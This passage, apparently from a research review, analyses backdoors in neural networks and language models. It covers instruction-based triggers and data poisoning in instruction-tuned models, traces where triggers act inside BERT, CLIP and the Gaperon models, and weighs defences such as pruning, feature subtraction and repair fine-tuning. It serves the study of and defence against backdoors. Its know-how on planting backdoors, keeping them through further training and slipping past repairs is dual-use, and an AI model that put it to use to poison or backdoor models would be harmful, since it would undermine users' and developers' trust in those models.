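In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used a whole instruction as the trigger and left the texts and their labels unchanged. On the original tasks, their most effective kind of instruction had success rates between 88.5% and 99.3% in FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5. They then tested the backdoored models on 15 unseen datasets, including tasks about sentiment, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another.

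Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the old target word, regardless of the new task's labels. For example, a model that learned to answer "Yes" when asked whether a film review is positive might also answer "Yes" when asked whether one sentence follows from another, though the word no longer expresses an opinion about a film. They report high success rates on the new datasets, which shows that a target word can carry over to a new task even when its meaning changes.

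Wan and colleagues instead counted the trigger as successful when it produced whichever label was favourable in the new task. The two studies suggest that a backdoor can attach to a particular word or to a broader idea such as approval. They don't show which is more common, because they used different triggers, models and measures of success.

The target word may also not be one of the new task's labels. One of Xu and colleagues' backdoors targeted "Abbreviation", a label from a task that classifies questions by type. A user might well notice if the model gave that answer to a question about sentiment. Many systems prevent such answers by choosing only among the permitted labels, as Sivapiromrat and colleagues did. The old target then can't appear, and the trigger's effect depends on how it changes the permitted labels' scores. The result may look as arbitrary as it does with a new head,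 but the attacker can at least calculate it in advance.

Xu and colleagues also trained the backdoored models further on other datasets. The original backdoor still succeeded at least 97% of the time in eight of 12 combinations, and between 73.9% and 84.7% of the time in the other four. Their conclusion that success did not decrease significantly is too strong for the sentiment backdoor, whose success rate fell from 99.3% to 78.9% after training on hate speech. Even so, these backdoors lasted much better than the ordinary ones that faded when language models were trained on programming and mathematics, possibly because all the later tasks here were also classification tasks.

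When the labels are given as words, the user can add examples of what each label means to the prompt, which a fixed head doesn't allow. In LLaMA2 with 70 billion parameters, two correct examples for each label reduced a sentiment backdoor's success rate from 96.5% to 48.6%. This was on the original task, so it's uncertain how much such examples would help on a new one.

### When tasks share no label words

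The trigger's meaning carries over less reliably when tasks don't have similar answers. In their attempt to disrupt every task, Wan and colleagues trained models to repeat the trigger phrase whenever it appeared in the input, then tested them on 119 unseen tasks, including writing titles and rewording questions. The trigger still disrupted the new tasks, but the models often failed to repeat the phrase and instead produced fragments averaging two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model.

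The backdoor spread to unseen tasks only if the attacker had poisoned many tasks. Wan and colleagues always used 756 poisoned examples but varied the number of tasks they divided them among. With two poisoned tasks, adding the trigger lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With 36, it lowered them by 42.9 to 46.0 points.

*ShadowCoT* (2025) found partial transfer between reasoning tasks. In Mistral-7B, a backdoor learned on algebra problems succeeded 33.1% of the time on school mathematics, and one learned on formal proofs succeeded 30.3% of the time on questions that need everyday knowledge. The paper describes these rates as considerable, but they are far below those for sentiment and toxicity.

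An instruction can also keep unwanted behaviour within one task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used no trigger. They trained 12 language models to insert something, such as a country's name, whenever the task was to write a certain kind of text. When the task was writing poems, the insertion appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average, but in only 0.47% of outputs for unrelated tasks.

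This is a different attack, and a country's name would look out of place in many of the unrelated tasks, but it shows that a model's behaviour can depend on the instruction. The encoders in Zhang and colleagues' confinement experiments had to infer the kind of task from the text alone, without an instruction. An instruction-tuned model is given the task description, which should make it easier to confine a trigger to one task or activate it across a chosen family of tasks.

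### Comparison with new heads

With new heads, the same trigger and target could make one model label nearly every encyclopaedia entry Animal and another label nearly every entry Company. The new tasks for the instruction-tuned models often had a recognisably favourable or unfavourable answer, and the models already represented the words for it. Shared label words can therefore give a trigger a stable meaning that a new head doesn't give it.

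However, part of the contrast probably comes from the choice of tasks. Wan and colleagues moved from sentiment and toxicity tasks to others of the same kind, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose unrelated tasks. When they moved a backdoor between two sets of film reviews instead, it often kept its meaning despite the new head.

A direct comparison would use one backdoored language model to classify the same triggered texts on one new task, once with written labels and once with a new head. To test whether the trigger is tied to the word "negative" or to unfavourable judgements, one could also ask the model to write "negative" for sports articles and "positive" for business articles. A trigger tied to the word would make the model write "negative" for business articles, misclassifying them as sports. A trigger tied to unfavourable judgements might have little effect, because neither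 answer would express one.

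## Which neurons, attention heads and layers carry the trigger?

Swapping whole encoders traced several CLIP backdoors to the image encoder, but did not show where in that encoder they are. Researchers narrow the search with two kinds of evidence. Response evidence shows that a part of the network behaves differently when the trigger is present. Causal evidence shows what happens to the backdoor when that part is changed, usually by ablation (switching it off).

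A part of the model can respond strongly to the trigger without affecting the answer. Suppose three units, A, B and C, all output 0 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones. Later layers add the outputs of A and B to the target label's score and ignore C. On clean inputs, the correct label leads the target by 6. Ablating C changes nothing, because no later layer uses it. Ablating only A leaves the backdoor working, because B still adds 10. To stop the backdoor, both A and B must be ablated. Measuring each unit's response would not distinguish C from A and B, and ablating one unit at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

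Ablation can also make a part look specific to the backdoor when the whole network depends on it, because switching it off stops the backdoor along with everything else. The result is informative about the backdoor only if the model still handles clean inputs well afterwards.

### Units that are quiet on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues found units in a traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested what happens when a defender removes such units. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't look for units that respond to it, so Liu and colleagues ranked units by their average activity on clean inputs and removed the least active first. They pruned only the last convolutional layer and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Fine-pruning follows this pruning with a little more training on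 clean data.

The experiments covered three backdoored networks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. In a network that recognized spoken digits, a noise pattern raised the predicted digit by one. In a traffic-sign network, a sticker caused the network to misidentify the type of sign. The table gives the attack success rate after each treatment.

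| Network | No treatment | Pruning only | Clean training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The combined treatment lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Pruning had no effect at first, because the least active units responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. It then removed units that responded only to the trigger, and attack success fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's units were gone, while clean accuracy barely changed. Further pruning removed units that also responded to clean inputs, and clean accuracy began to fall.

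This is good causal evidence that the three backdoors relied mainly on units that the ordinary task hardly used. It doesn't show how many such units there were, because many of the removed units did nothing on any input. After pruning, the backdoors in two networks still succeeded 13% and 35% of the time, so some of the trigger's effect probably passed through units that clean inputs also use.

Liu and colleagues argue that further training on clean data can't change units that clean data leave inactive, because their weights receive no gradient. Kumar and colleagues' result for linear encoders rests on similar reasoning. The argument fits the traffic-sign network, where clean training did little to remove the backdoor, but not the face network, where clean training removed it completely. Either the units that respond to the sunglasses were not fully inactive on clean faces, or changes elsewhere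 in the network cancelled their effect.

A backdoor can share its units with the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues also trained networks in which it did, and pruning units by their activity on clean inputs then largely failed to remove the backdoor. In the face network, attack success fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. A unit can serve both purposes because its output varies in strength, so the trigger can push it higher than clean inputs do or suppress it. Trigger-only units therefore seem to be a frequent but not necessary result of ordinary backdoor training in these networks.

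### Attention heads in BERT

Those three networks were convolutional, but BERT and most other language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream.

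For token $i$, an attention head computes

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the information the head takes from token $j$. The head computes the matrices $Q$ and $K$ from the token vectors, $d_k$ is the length of their rows, and the softmax makes each row of weights add up to 1. A large $A_{ij}$ has little effect on the answer if $v_j$ is small or points in a direction that later layers ignore.

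*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng et al., 2022) compared backdoored and clean sentiment classifiers, focusing on attention heads in which a large share of the tokens attend most to the same token. In many backdoored models, inserting the trigger redirected this attention to the trigger, regardless of the rest of the text. On IMDb reviews, 86% of backdoored models had at least one head that shifted this way from punctuation or BERT's marker tokens, compared with 1% of clean models. For heads that normally focus on emotional words such as "brilliant", the figures were 79% and 10%.

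The shift affected an average of about 26 out of 96 heads per backdoored IMDb model, most of them in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. This total is the sum of the averages for each type, so it may count some heads twice.

The ablation results are much weaker than the response results. With all heads active, the models misclassified 97% to 100% of triggered texts on the four datasets. Switching off every shifted head raised accuracy on these texts by 22 to 32 percentage points, to only about 22% to 34%. Most triggered texts therefore still got the wrong label, although Lyu and colleagues present the test as a way to validate that the attention shift is the main cause of the backdoor. The cause of the gain is also a little uncertain, because switching off a quarter of the heads could push a model towards guessing, which would also raise accuracy from near zero. A comparison with randomly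 chosen heads would help to settle this.

Attention shifts and ablation also rank the types of head differently. On IMDb, about 70% of the heads that focus on emotional words shifted to the trigger, compared with about 29% of those that focus on punctuation and markers. But ablating the shifted emotional-word heads recovered only 2.2 points of accuracy, while ablating the shifted punctuation and marker heads recovered 22.3. There were nearly three times as many shifted punctuation and marker heads, which explains only part of the difference.

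In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor in BERT's sentence vectors and then reused the model for a new task, classification. BERT represents a whole text by the final vector of a marker token at its start. In the last four layers, this token attended more to the trigger than it did in a model with Shen and colleagues' backdoor. Because they compared two backdoored models and did no ablation, the result shows only that late-layer attention to a trigger can persist under a new classifier.

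Choosing heads by their causal contribution seems to give a smaller set. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* selects heads this way in language models that generate text, and describes the responsible heads as relatively sparse. Its main ablation covers about 3% of all heads, compared with roughly a quarter in BERT. The models and backdoors also differ, so the selection method may not be the only reason for the difference.

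### Heads and MLPs in CLIP

CLIP's image encoder can also be a transformer, with patches of the picture in place of words. This makes a more exact accounting possible, because the final image vector is approximately a sum of contributions from the heads and MLPs:

$$g(x) \approx \sum_{\ell,h} c^{\ell,h}(x) + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell}(x) + \text{constant},$$

where $c^{\ell,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and $m^\ell$ that of the layer's MLP. If $\Delta$ marks the change that a trigger makes to each term, the trigger displacement is

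$$d \approx \sum_{\ell,h} \Delta c^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} \Delta m^{\ell}.$$

With a new linear classifier on the encoder, each part changes label $k$'s score by $w_k \cdot \Delta c^{\ell,h}$ or $w_k \cdot \Delta m^\ell$, so a part's importance depends on the label set. An attention head that adds nothing to the old target's score could be the one that pushes triggered pictures to a label in a downstream task. Ablation results from the backdoor task may therefore not hold for the downstream task.

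The contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so each can be matched with words. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) labels 64 late attention heads this way and finds that some have specific roles, such as counting or location.

*C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare two CLIP models, one trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and the other on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. For each of four heads, it listed the five best-matching concepts, once for pictures without the trigger and once for pictures with it. The table shows how many of the five stayed the same.

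| Head | Clean training | Backdoor training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Layer 22, head 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 23, head 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | 4 | 5 |

In the clean model, which serves as a control, the patch hardly changes these heads' concepts. After backdoor training, three of the four heads changed almost completely. Hu and colleagues conclude that the changes are concentrated in later layers and likely explain the attack's high success rate. The table is weak evidence for both claims, because all four heads come from late layers, with no early ones for comparison, and no ablation tested whether the changed heads matter.

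The head that didn't change fits a finding by He, Zhang and colleagues (2025). *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* measured how several attacks affect each component's contribution. Backdoors triggered by a local patch mainly affected attention heads in the last layer, although some heads there kept their ordinary roles, such as colour or location. When the trigger was spread over the whole picture, the backdoor mainly affected MLPs across several late layers.

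One possible reason is that a patch covers only a small part of the picture, so attention has to carry its effect to the rest. A change to the whole picture is already present at every position, where the MLPs can act on it directly. He et al. also report that they could defend against attacks by repairing the outputs of affected heads. This is some causal evidence that those heads play a role, and it is stronger evidence than a change in concepts alone.

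### Early MLPs in a language model

The evidence from BERT and CLIP points to late layers, but *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that early MLPs mattered most in a text-generating model with 355 million parameters. Replacing a single early MLP's output with its average, a method called mean ablation, lowered the attack success rate from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. In much smaller toy models, ablating one MLP removed the backdoor completely, so the backdoor seems to be spread over more parts in the larger model.

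Removing parts of the first layer made the larger model's text incoherent, so ablation couldn't separate the backdoor from ordinary language processing in this case. The backdoor was also weak before ablation, so it may not be typical of backdoors that succeed almost every time.

A backdoored network has to detect the trigger before it can change its output, so early and late parts of the network can both matter if they handle different steps. The most detailed evidence for this division comes from the Gaperon models.

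### A trigger traced through Gaperon

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless triggers during pre-training, each a phrase of three Latin words. One phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. The models generate text rather than classify it. They score every possible next token much as a linear head scores labels, but none of the experiments below tested them with a new set of labels.

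Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place. They then repeated the run with noise, but copied in the output of one part from the triggered run. If $L$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, the part's contribution is

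$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{noise}}}{L_{\text{trigger}} - L_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Recovery is 100% if the part restores the whole effect by itself and 0% if it restores none of it.

The trigger phrase has nine tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so information about the other eight has to reach that position. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7, out of 32, move most of it there. No single head had a recovery above about 3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

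Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens mostly disabled it, reducing the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%. Reordering the three words while keeping each word intact left the success rate at 96% or higher, except for a full reversal, which lowered it to 69.8%. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then combine the words mostly regardless of order.

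Between layers 8 and 30, almost no individual part had a positive recovery, yet the signal was still there. In a test of this, corrupting the last position's vector at any single layer eliminated the preference for French. Part of this result is unavoidable, because every prediction depends on the last position and corrupting it can produce nonsense. But in the middle layers the trigger's other tokens were still intact, and later heads could in principle have read them again. The preference did not recover, which suggests that there was no second route for the signal.

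Ordinary probes missed the signal in many of these layers. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. These probes, which distinguished French from English, recognised natural French at every layer. But on triggered English text, their estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then rose to almost 1 at the last layer.

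Here a signal affects the model's output without producing the expected probe response, whereas in the reverse case a component responds to the trigger but has no effect on the output. A linear probe detects movement along one direction $p$, so it can't detect a signal $t$ for which $p \cdot t = 0$. Kulumba and colleagues therefore describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French. Their check only partly supports this, because they could identify a stable French direction only in layers 0 to 5 and so had no clear direction to compare the signal with in later layers. It is safer to conclude that a probe trained on ordinary French doesn't recognise this signal, though one trained on triggered examples might.

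The last layer's MLP then turns the signal into a preference for French tokens, with a recovery of about 62%. Attention in layer 17 had the next-largest recovery, at 22%, but the figure varied a lot between prompts. Switching that attention off did not reduce the trigger's effect much, so its role is unclear.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the trigger's representation formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers in all three model sizes. They also compared the ten heads that contributed most to the trigger's effect with the ten that contributed most to continuing ordinary French or German text in the same language. The two sets shared between three and six heads. Dividing the number of shared heads by the number of different heads in the two sets gives an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected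 by chance.

The trigger thus seems to work partly through heads that the model already used to select a language. Ablating the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, as expected if it relies on those heads. For French, ablation had no significant effect in the two larger models, so the French heads were not necessary there, although patching them had a measurable effect. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it.

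The two studies' results partly differ for the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest shared heads for French in the 8-billion-parameter model in layers 27 and 30, where the other study found no positive contribution. This may be because Lasnier and colleagues replaced the trigger with other Latin phrases instead of noise and measured a different output.

### Features that detect, route and read out the trigger

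Corrupting the whole vector at the last position stops the trigger but also damages the model. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to split that vector into smaller pieces with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector $x$ from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j .$$

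Each $d_j$ is a direction, or feature, and $h_j \ge 0$ is its strength. Training makes most of the $h_j$ zero for any given input. The aim is for each active feature to represent one recognisable thing.

They first measured how well each feature identifies the trigger, using F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts. Those texts included ordinary requests to translate into French or German, so a feature for French in general would score poorly. They then set selected features to zero on triggered prompts, and separately added a feature to prompts without the trigger. The table gives three results for French in the 8-billion-parameter model.

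| Features | Best F1 | French on triggered prompts, before and after ablation | French without the trigger after adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 15 | 1.00 | no drop | 1% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 82% to 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | 71% to 77% | at most 3% |

The attention feature is a detecting feature. It identifies the trigger perfectly, but the model switches to French with or without the feature. It may resemble unit C in the earlier example, whose output no later layer uses, or unit A, which had a backup. The layer-15 features in the residual stream are routing features because they carry the signal that later layers use. The layer-31 features are readout features. They are active on most triggered prompts but also on much ordinary French, and they reflect an output language that was already determined earlier in the model.

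The result for the residual stream is plausible because a head's output is only one of many terms added to the stream, while a feature of the stream can combine contributions from all earlier parts of the model. Ablating the feature removes those contributions together.

Stopping the behaviour was generally easier than producing it. For the German trigger, ablating features in layer 15 lowered the rate of German from 92% to zero. But in a layer-by-layer test of both models, using autoencoders trained on extra triggered text, adding a single German feature to a prompt without the trigger never produced German more than 1% of the time. A feature can be necessary for a backdoor without being sufficient for it. One direction may have been too little partly because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. This can't be the only reason, because a feature from another autoencoder,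 trained on text without the trigger, made the larger model produce German 93% of the time.

In the larger model, 13 of 27 layers had at least one feature that identified both the French and the German trigger well. The smaller model had no such feature in the ten layers compared. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the larger model has a partly reusable component for detecting triggers, though two triggers planted in the same way are limited evidence for this.

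### Why the location differs

These studies found backdoors in different places partly because they used different types of trigger. He and colleagues give the most direct evidence, because they compared patches with whole-picture changes in the same kind of model. In text, early attention heads have to combine the tokens of a nine-token phrase before the model can recognise it, a step that a one-word trigger might not need. Kulumba and colleagues caution that single-token triggers may work through quite different circuits.

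A network's architecture limits where the trigger signal can go. Convolutional networks like those Liu and colleagues pruned have no attention heads, so the signal has to pass through their convolutional units and the layers on top. In Gaperon, trigger information collects at the last position because the model predicts the next token from there. BERT classifiers usually take their features from the marker token's final vector, and information from the trigger can still reach that token in the last layers. This may be why the attention shifts in BERT appear so late.

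The attacker's training method also affects where the trigger is carried, partly because it determines which weights can change. NIST's original code planted backdoors only in the classifier on top of BERT, so none of BERT's heads could hold them. Lyu and colleagues adapted the code so that training changed both BERT and the classifier. For CLIP, Xiang and colleagues distinguish attacks that enter through image representations, the link between images and text, or text alone.

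Which layers researchers test, and how they test them, also affects where the backdoor appears to be. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, so their results can't show whether earlier layers held part of the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues repeated some of their tests on Gaperon with common English words in place of noise. Recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, although the later layers they checked gave nearly the same results with both methods. Where the circuit appears to start therefore depends partly on what replaces the trigger.

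## Does removing the trigger's feature remove the backdoor?

Removing a feature is a stricter test of where a backdoor is than looking for parts of the model that respond to the trigger, because a feature can identify the trigger without affecting the answer, as in Gaperon. If a backdoor works by shifting the model's features in a particular way, cancelling that shift should stop the trigger from working and leave clean inputs unaffected.

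Most studies test a repair only by checking whether the known trigger still works with the original labels. A repair can pass this test and still be incomplete. The repaired model might respond to other patterns as it once did to the trigger. Or its classification head might be unaffected by a shift that the encoder still produces, which would leave a new head trained on that encoder exposed.

### The trigger direction

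Let $x_i$ be a clean input, $x'_i$ the same input with the trigger, and $g_\ell$ the features at layer $\ell$. The average displacement and the trigger direction are

$$\bar d_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(g_\ell(x'_i) - g_\ell(x_i)\big), \qquad \hat d_\ell = \frac{\bar d_\ell}{\lVert \bar d_\ell \rVert}.$$

Because both sets contain the same inputs, $\bar d_\ell$ is also the difference between the average triggered and clean feature vectors. If the sets contained unrelated inputs, this difference would partly reflect their content. For example, if most triggered pictures were stop signs and most clean ones were speed limit signs, its direction would partly separate the two kinds of sign.

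The formula gives a direction for almost any network and pattern, even a clean network that barely responds to the pattern, because scaling the average shift to length one discards its size. Researchers therefore have to test whether the direction affects the model's answers.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) reproduced a backdoor's effect without the trigger by shifting the features of clean pictures in one direction. They used a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10, and measured the backdoor direction in the features just before the head. They then shifted the features of 100 clean pictures along it. The average probability of the target label was about 7% with no shift, about 90% when the shift was 0.6 times as long as the one the trigger itself causes, and almost 100% at the full length.

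But the direction may not be specific to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that it raises the target label's score a lot and the other scores little. A shift towards the average features of real target-class pictures would presumably do much the same, even in a clean network. They don't report comparing the direction with that shift or with a random direction of the same length.

If the trigger direction largely coincides with, for example, the direction the model uses to recognise airplanes, ablating it on every input would also make the model worse at recognising them.

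### Subtracting the displacement

Ahlers and colleagues avoid that problem by correcting only inputs that a separate detector has flagged. Their method, FIRE, subtracts the average displacement from the features while the model runs, without changing the weights. The CIFAR-10 results described earlier come from a larger test of seven attacks on three combinations of network and dataset. The table shows two of these combinations, both with an 18-layer network. GTSRB is a dataset of images of German traffic signs.

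| Attack | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Triggered, after repair | Best depth | GTSRB, clean accuracy | Triggered, after repair | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.84% | 91.66% | 2 | 96.05% | 96.49% | 3 |
| Blended | 93.57% | 92.97% | 1 | 97.05% | 95.56% | 1 |
| Blind | 80.17% | 76.48% | 3 | 57.28% | 57.02% | 2 |
| Bpp | 90.99% | 85.70% | 3 | 96.79% | 84.96% | 3 |
| FTrojan | 93.56% | 93.52% | 1 | 98.11% | 97.92% | 1 |
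| Input-aware | 91.28% | 88.13% | 5 | 97.51% | 84.10% | 5 |
| WaNet | 91.19% | 89.69% | 3 | 96.80% | 96.14% | 3 |

Without repair, accuracy on triggered pictures was below 10% in every case except Blind on GTSRB, where the model had trained badly. Ahlers and colleagues say the best correction came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in over half of the 21 combinations, but their results show this in only ten. The gap was less than five points in 18.

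These results support the idea that a backdoor acts through a displacement, and they hold for quite different triggers. However, the figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of five depths, selected using accuracy on triggered pictures. The best depth was the same on both datasets for five of the seven attacks, so it seems to depend mainly on the type of trigger.

A variant comes closer to ablating the direction itself. If $\mu$ is the average clean feature vector, it replaces the features $g$ with

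$$g - \frac{(g-\mu)\cdot \bar d}{\lVert \bar d\rVert^2}\,\bar d .$$

A variant of plain subtraction sets every picture's position along the direction to the clean average, instead of moving every picture back by the same amount. It improved the results for BadNets, Blended and FTrojan but made them worse for the input-aware attack and WaNet. The worse results may occur because pictures of different classes normally have different positions along the direction, and the variant erases those differences.

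A defender in practice doesn't have matched pictures with and without the trigger. The working version of FIRE starts with 100 clean pictures and improves its estimate as flagged pictures arrive:

$$\bar d \approx \tfrac12\big(\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\big) + \tfrac12\big(\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{altered}}\big).$$

The altered pictures are blurred, recoloured copies of the flagged ones. These changes tend to damage a trigger more than the picture's content, so the second difference should be mostly the trigger's effect. The first difference is unreliable at the start because, with only one flagged picture, subtracting the whole difference would turn that picture's features into the clean average, and the classifier's answer would no longer depend on the picture.

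By the tenth flagged picture, FIRE's accuracy on triggered inputs ranged from 42% to 89% over the 21 combinations, with a median of 71%. This was still well below the accuracy achieved with the known displacement, but in every combination it was higher than that of ZIP, an existing method that cleans the picture with an image generator. FIRE was also faster, taking 12 to 26 milliseconds compared with about 1.4 seconds for ZIP.

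Ahlers and colleagues also tested a detector that makes mistakes. When 20% of the flagged pictures were clean, average accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures fell only from 72.8% to 68.5%. They don't report what happened to the clean pictures. FIRE tries the depths in order and outputs the first label that differs from the original, so any change to the label of a correctly classified clean picture would be an error.

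FIRE cancels the backdoor's effect on one input at a time. The backdoor stays in the weights, so a triggered picture that the detector misses will still get the target label.

### Reconstructing the displacement from clean data

A defender who has neither the trigger nor flagged inputs can't measure the displacement at all. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate it from clean pictures and the head's weights. For each label $k$ they calculate the smallest single shift $s_k$ that would move every clean reference picture to that label:

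$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot\big(g(x_i) + s_k\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k .$$

Apart from the head's constants, which it omits, this is the condition derived earlier for a trigger that sends every input to one label.

Backdoor training should make the required shift unusually small for the target label, because it moves that label's boundary closer to the clean data. The target label had the smallest shift in all 18 combinations of six attacks and three datasets, always by a wide margin. Iwahana and colleagues ran the same calculation on a clean network for each dataset, and no label stood out enough to cross their threshold. On CIFAR-10, the target label's shift also closely matched the true displacement in a neuron-by-neuron plot.

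They argue that the displacement must be small because the trigger barely changes the picture. That doesn't follow, since a network can amplify a faint pattern, and *Training with More Confidence* found unusually high activations on triggered pictures. Their argument only partly explains the close match found in the experiments.

To repair the model, they fine-tune it on clean pictures with the loss

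$$\sum_i \ell\big(h(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \beta \sum_i \ell\big(h(g(x_i) + s_t),\, y_i\big),$$

where $h$ is the head, $s_t$ the reconstructed shift for the target label and $\beta$ a weighting factor. The second sum teaches the model to keep giving the correct label after the shift. The defender needs some clean data for this, 5% of the training set in these experiments. The table gives averages over the six attacks.

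| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.73% | 92.24% | 99.71% | 2.43% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.20% | 89.40% | 99.54% | 1.73% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.23% | 93.94% | 98.95% | 2.39% |

The repair reduced clean accuracy more on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the accuracy of the network with a BadNets backdoor fell from 61.98% to 56.33%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, BadNets still succeeded 10.88% of the time after the repair, more than any other attack. This fits the FIRE results, in which subtracting the BadNets displacement worked less well just before the head than at earlier depths.

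Fine-pruning left the BadNets backdoor working 100% of the time in ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so these backdoors evidently did not depend on the units that fine-pruning removes. Iwahana and colleagues say that their method, which reconstructs the displacement, was substantially better than its competitors on GTSRB. But SAU, a method that doesn't try to identify the backdoor's neurons, reduced average attack success to 0.09% and had a slightly higher overall score. Successful removal is therefore weak evidence about where a backdoor was, because different kinds of retraining can remove it.

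### Would a repair survive a new head?

All the repairs above kept the original labels. The mathematics of the reconstruction gives some reason to doubt that its benefits would carry over to a new head. The smallest shift always has the form

$$s_k = \sum_{j \ne k} \lambda_j\,(w_k - w_j), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0,$$

so it consists only of directions that the old head uses to tell labels apart. With ten labels there are at most nine such directions, whereas ResNet-18 has 512 features. Any part of the true displacement at right angles to those nine directions can't affect the old head's choice of label, and the reconstruction can't recover it. A new head may well respond to it.

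The fine-tuning also uses no triggered pictures, so nothing in the loss requires the encoder to stop producing the displacement. Fine-tuning can lower the loss by changing the head or by moving the features of different classes further apart. If most of the repair is in the head, replacing the head removes most of it.

FIRE could in principle protect any head, because restoring the clean features exactly at an early layer would make all the later features clean too. But accuracy on the old labels doesn't show that the features were restored exactly. They only have to fall on the correct side of the old head's boundaries, and a new head has different boundaries.

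In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues tested a repair with new labels. It greatly reduced the output shifts but left the encoder performing close to chance on its original task.

The image results suggest that removal doesn't have to be this destructive. A useful experiment would be to repair an image encoder with a loss of one or two points of clean accuracy, train several new heads on it, and measure how much the original trigger still shifts their outputs. A large shift would mean that the repair had mainly changed the old head.

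### Other patterns with the same effect

A repair might also be too narrow if it makes the model ignore one pattern while others still activate the backdoor. Abad and colleagues call these other patterns alternative triggers. They write in their abstract that they prove such triggers exist and are an inevitable result of backdoor training, but the paper contains no theorem, only a definition, an assumption and an informal geometric argument.

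They define a trigger as a transformation that changes an input only slightly and produces the target label with high probability. They assume that the trigger is robust, meaning that a triggered input still produces the target label after most small disturbances, and that the model is similarly robust on clean inputs. This assumption already implies trivial alternative triggers, made by adding a little noise to the original, but the paper's claim is about triggers that look different from the original.

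Any change to a picture that moves its features far enough along the trigger direction should produce the target label. Many different changes should do this, because an encoder compresses its input and so gives similar features to many different pictures. ResNet-18, for example, turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture into 512 features. If the encoder were linear, the picture changes that produce any given achievable feature shift would form a space of at least 2,560 dimensions.

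This makes alternative triggers plausible, but it doesn't prove that any of them are small changes to the image, and real encoders aren't linear. The same reasoning applies to every direction in every network, including the direction that makes a clean network output "airplane", so it doesn't show that backdoor training is what makes alternative triggers possible.

Abad and colleagues looked for small changes, specific to each picture, that produce the target label and move the features along the trigger direction. They tested four attacks on three datasets with two networks, for 24 combinations in total. The alternative triggers' success rate ranged from 63% to 100% and was above 90% in 18 of the combinations.

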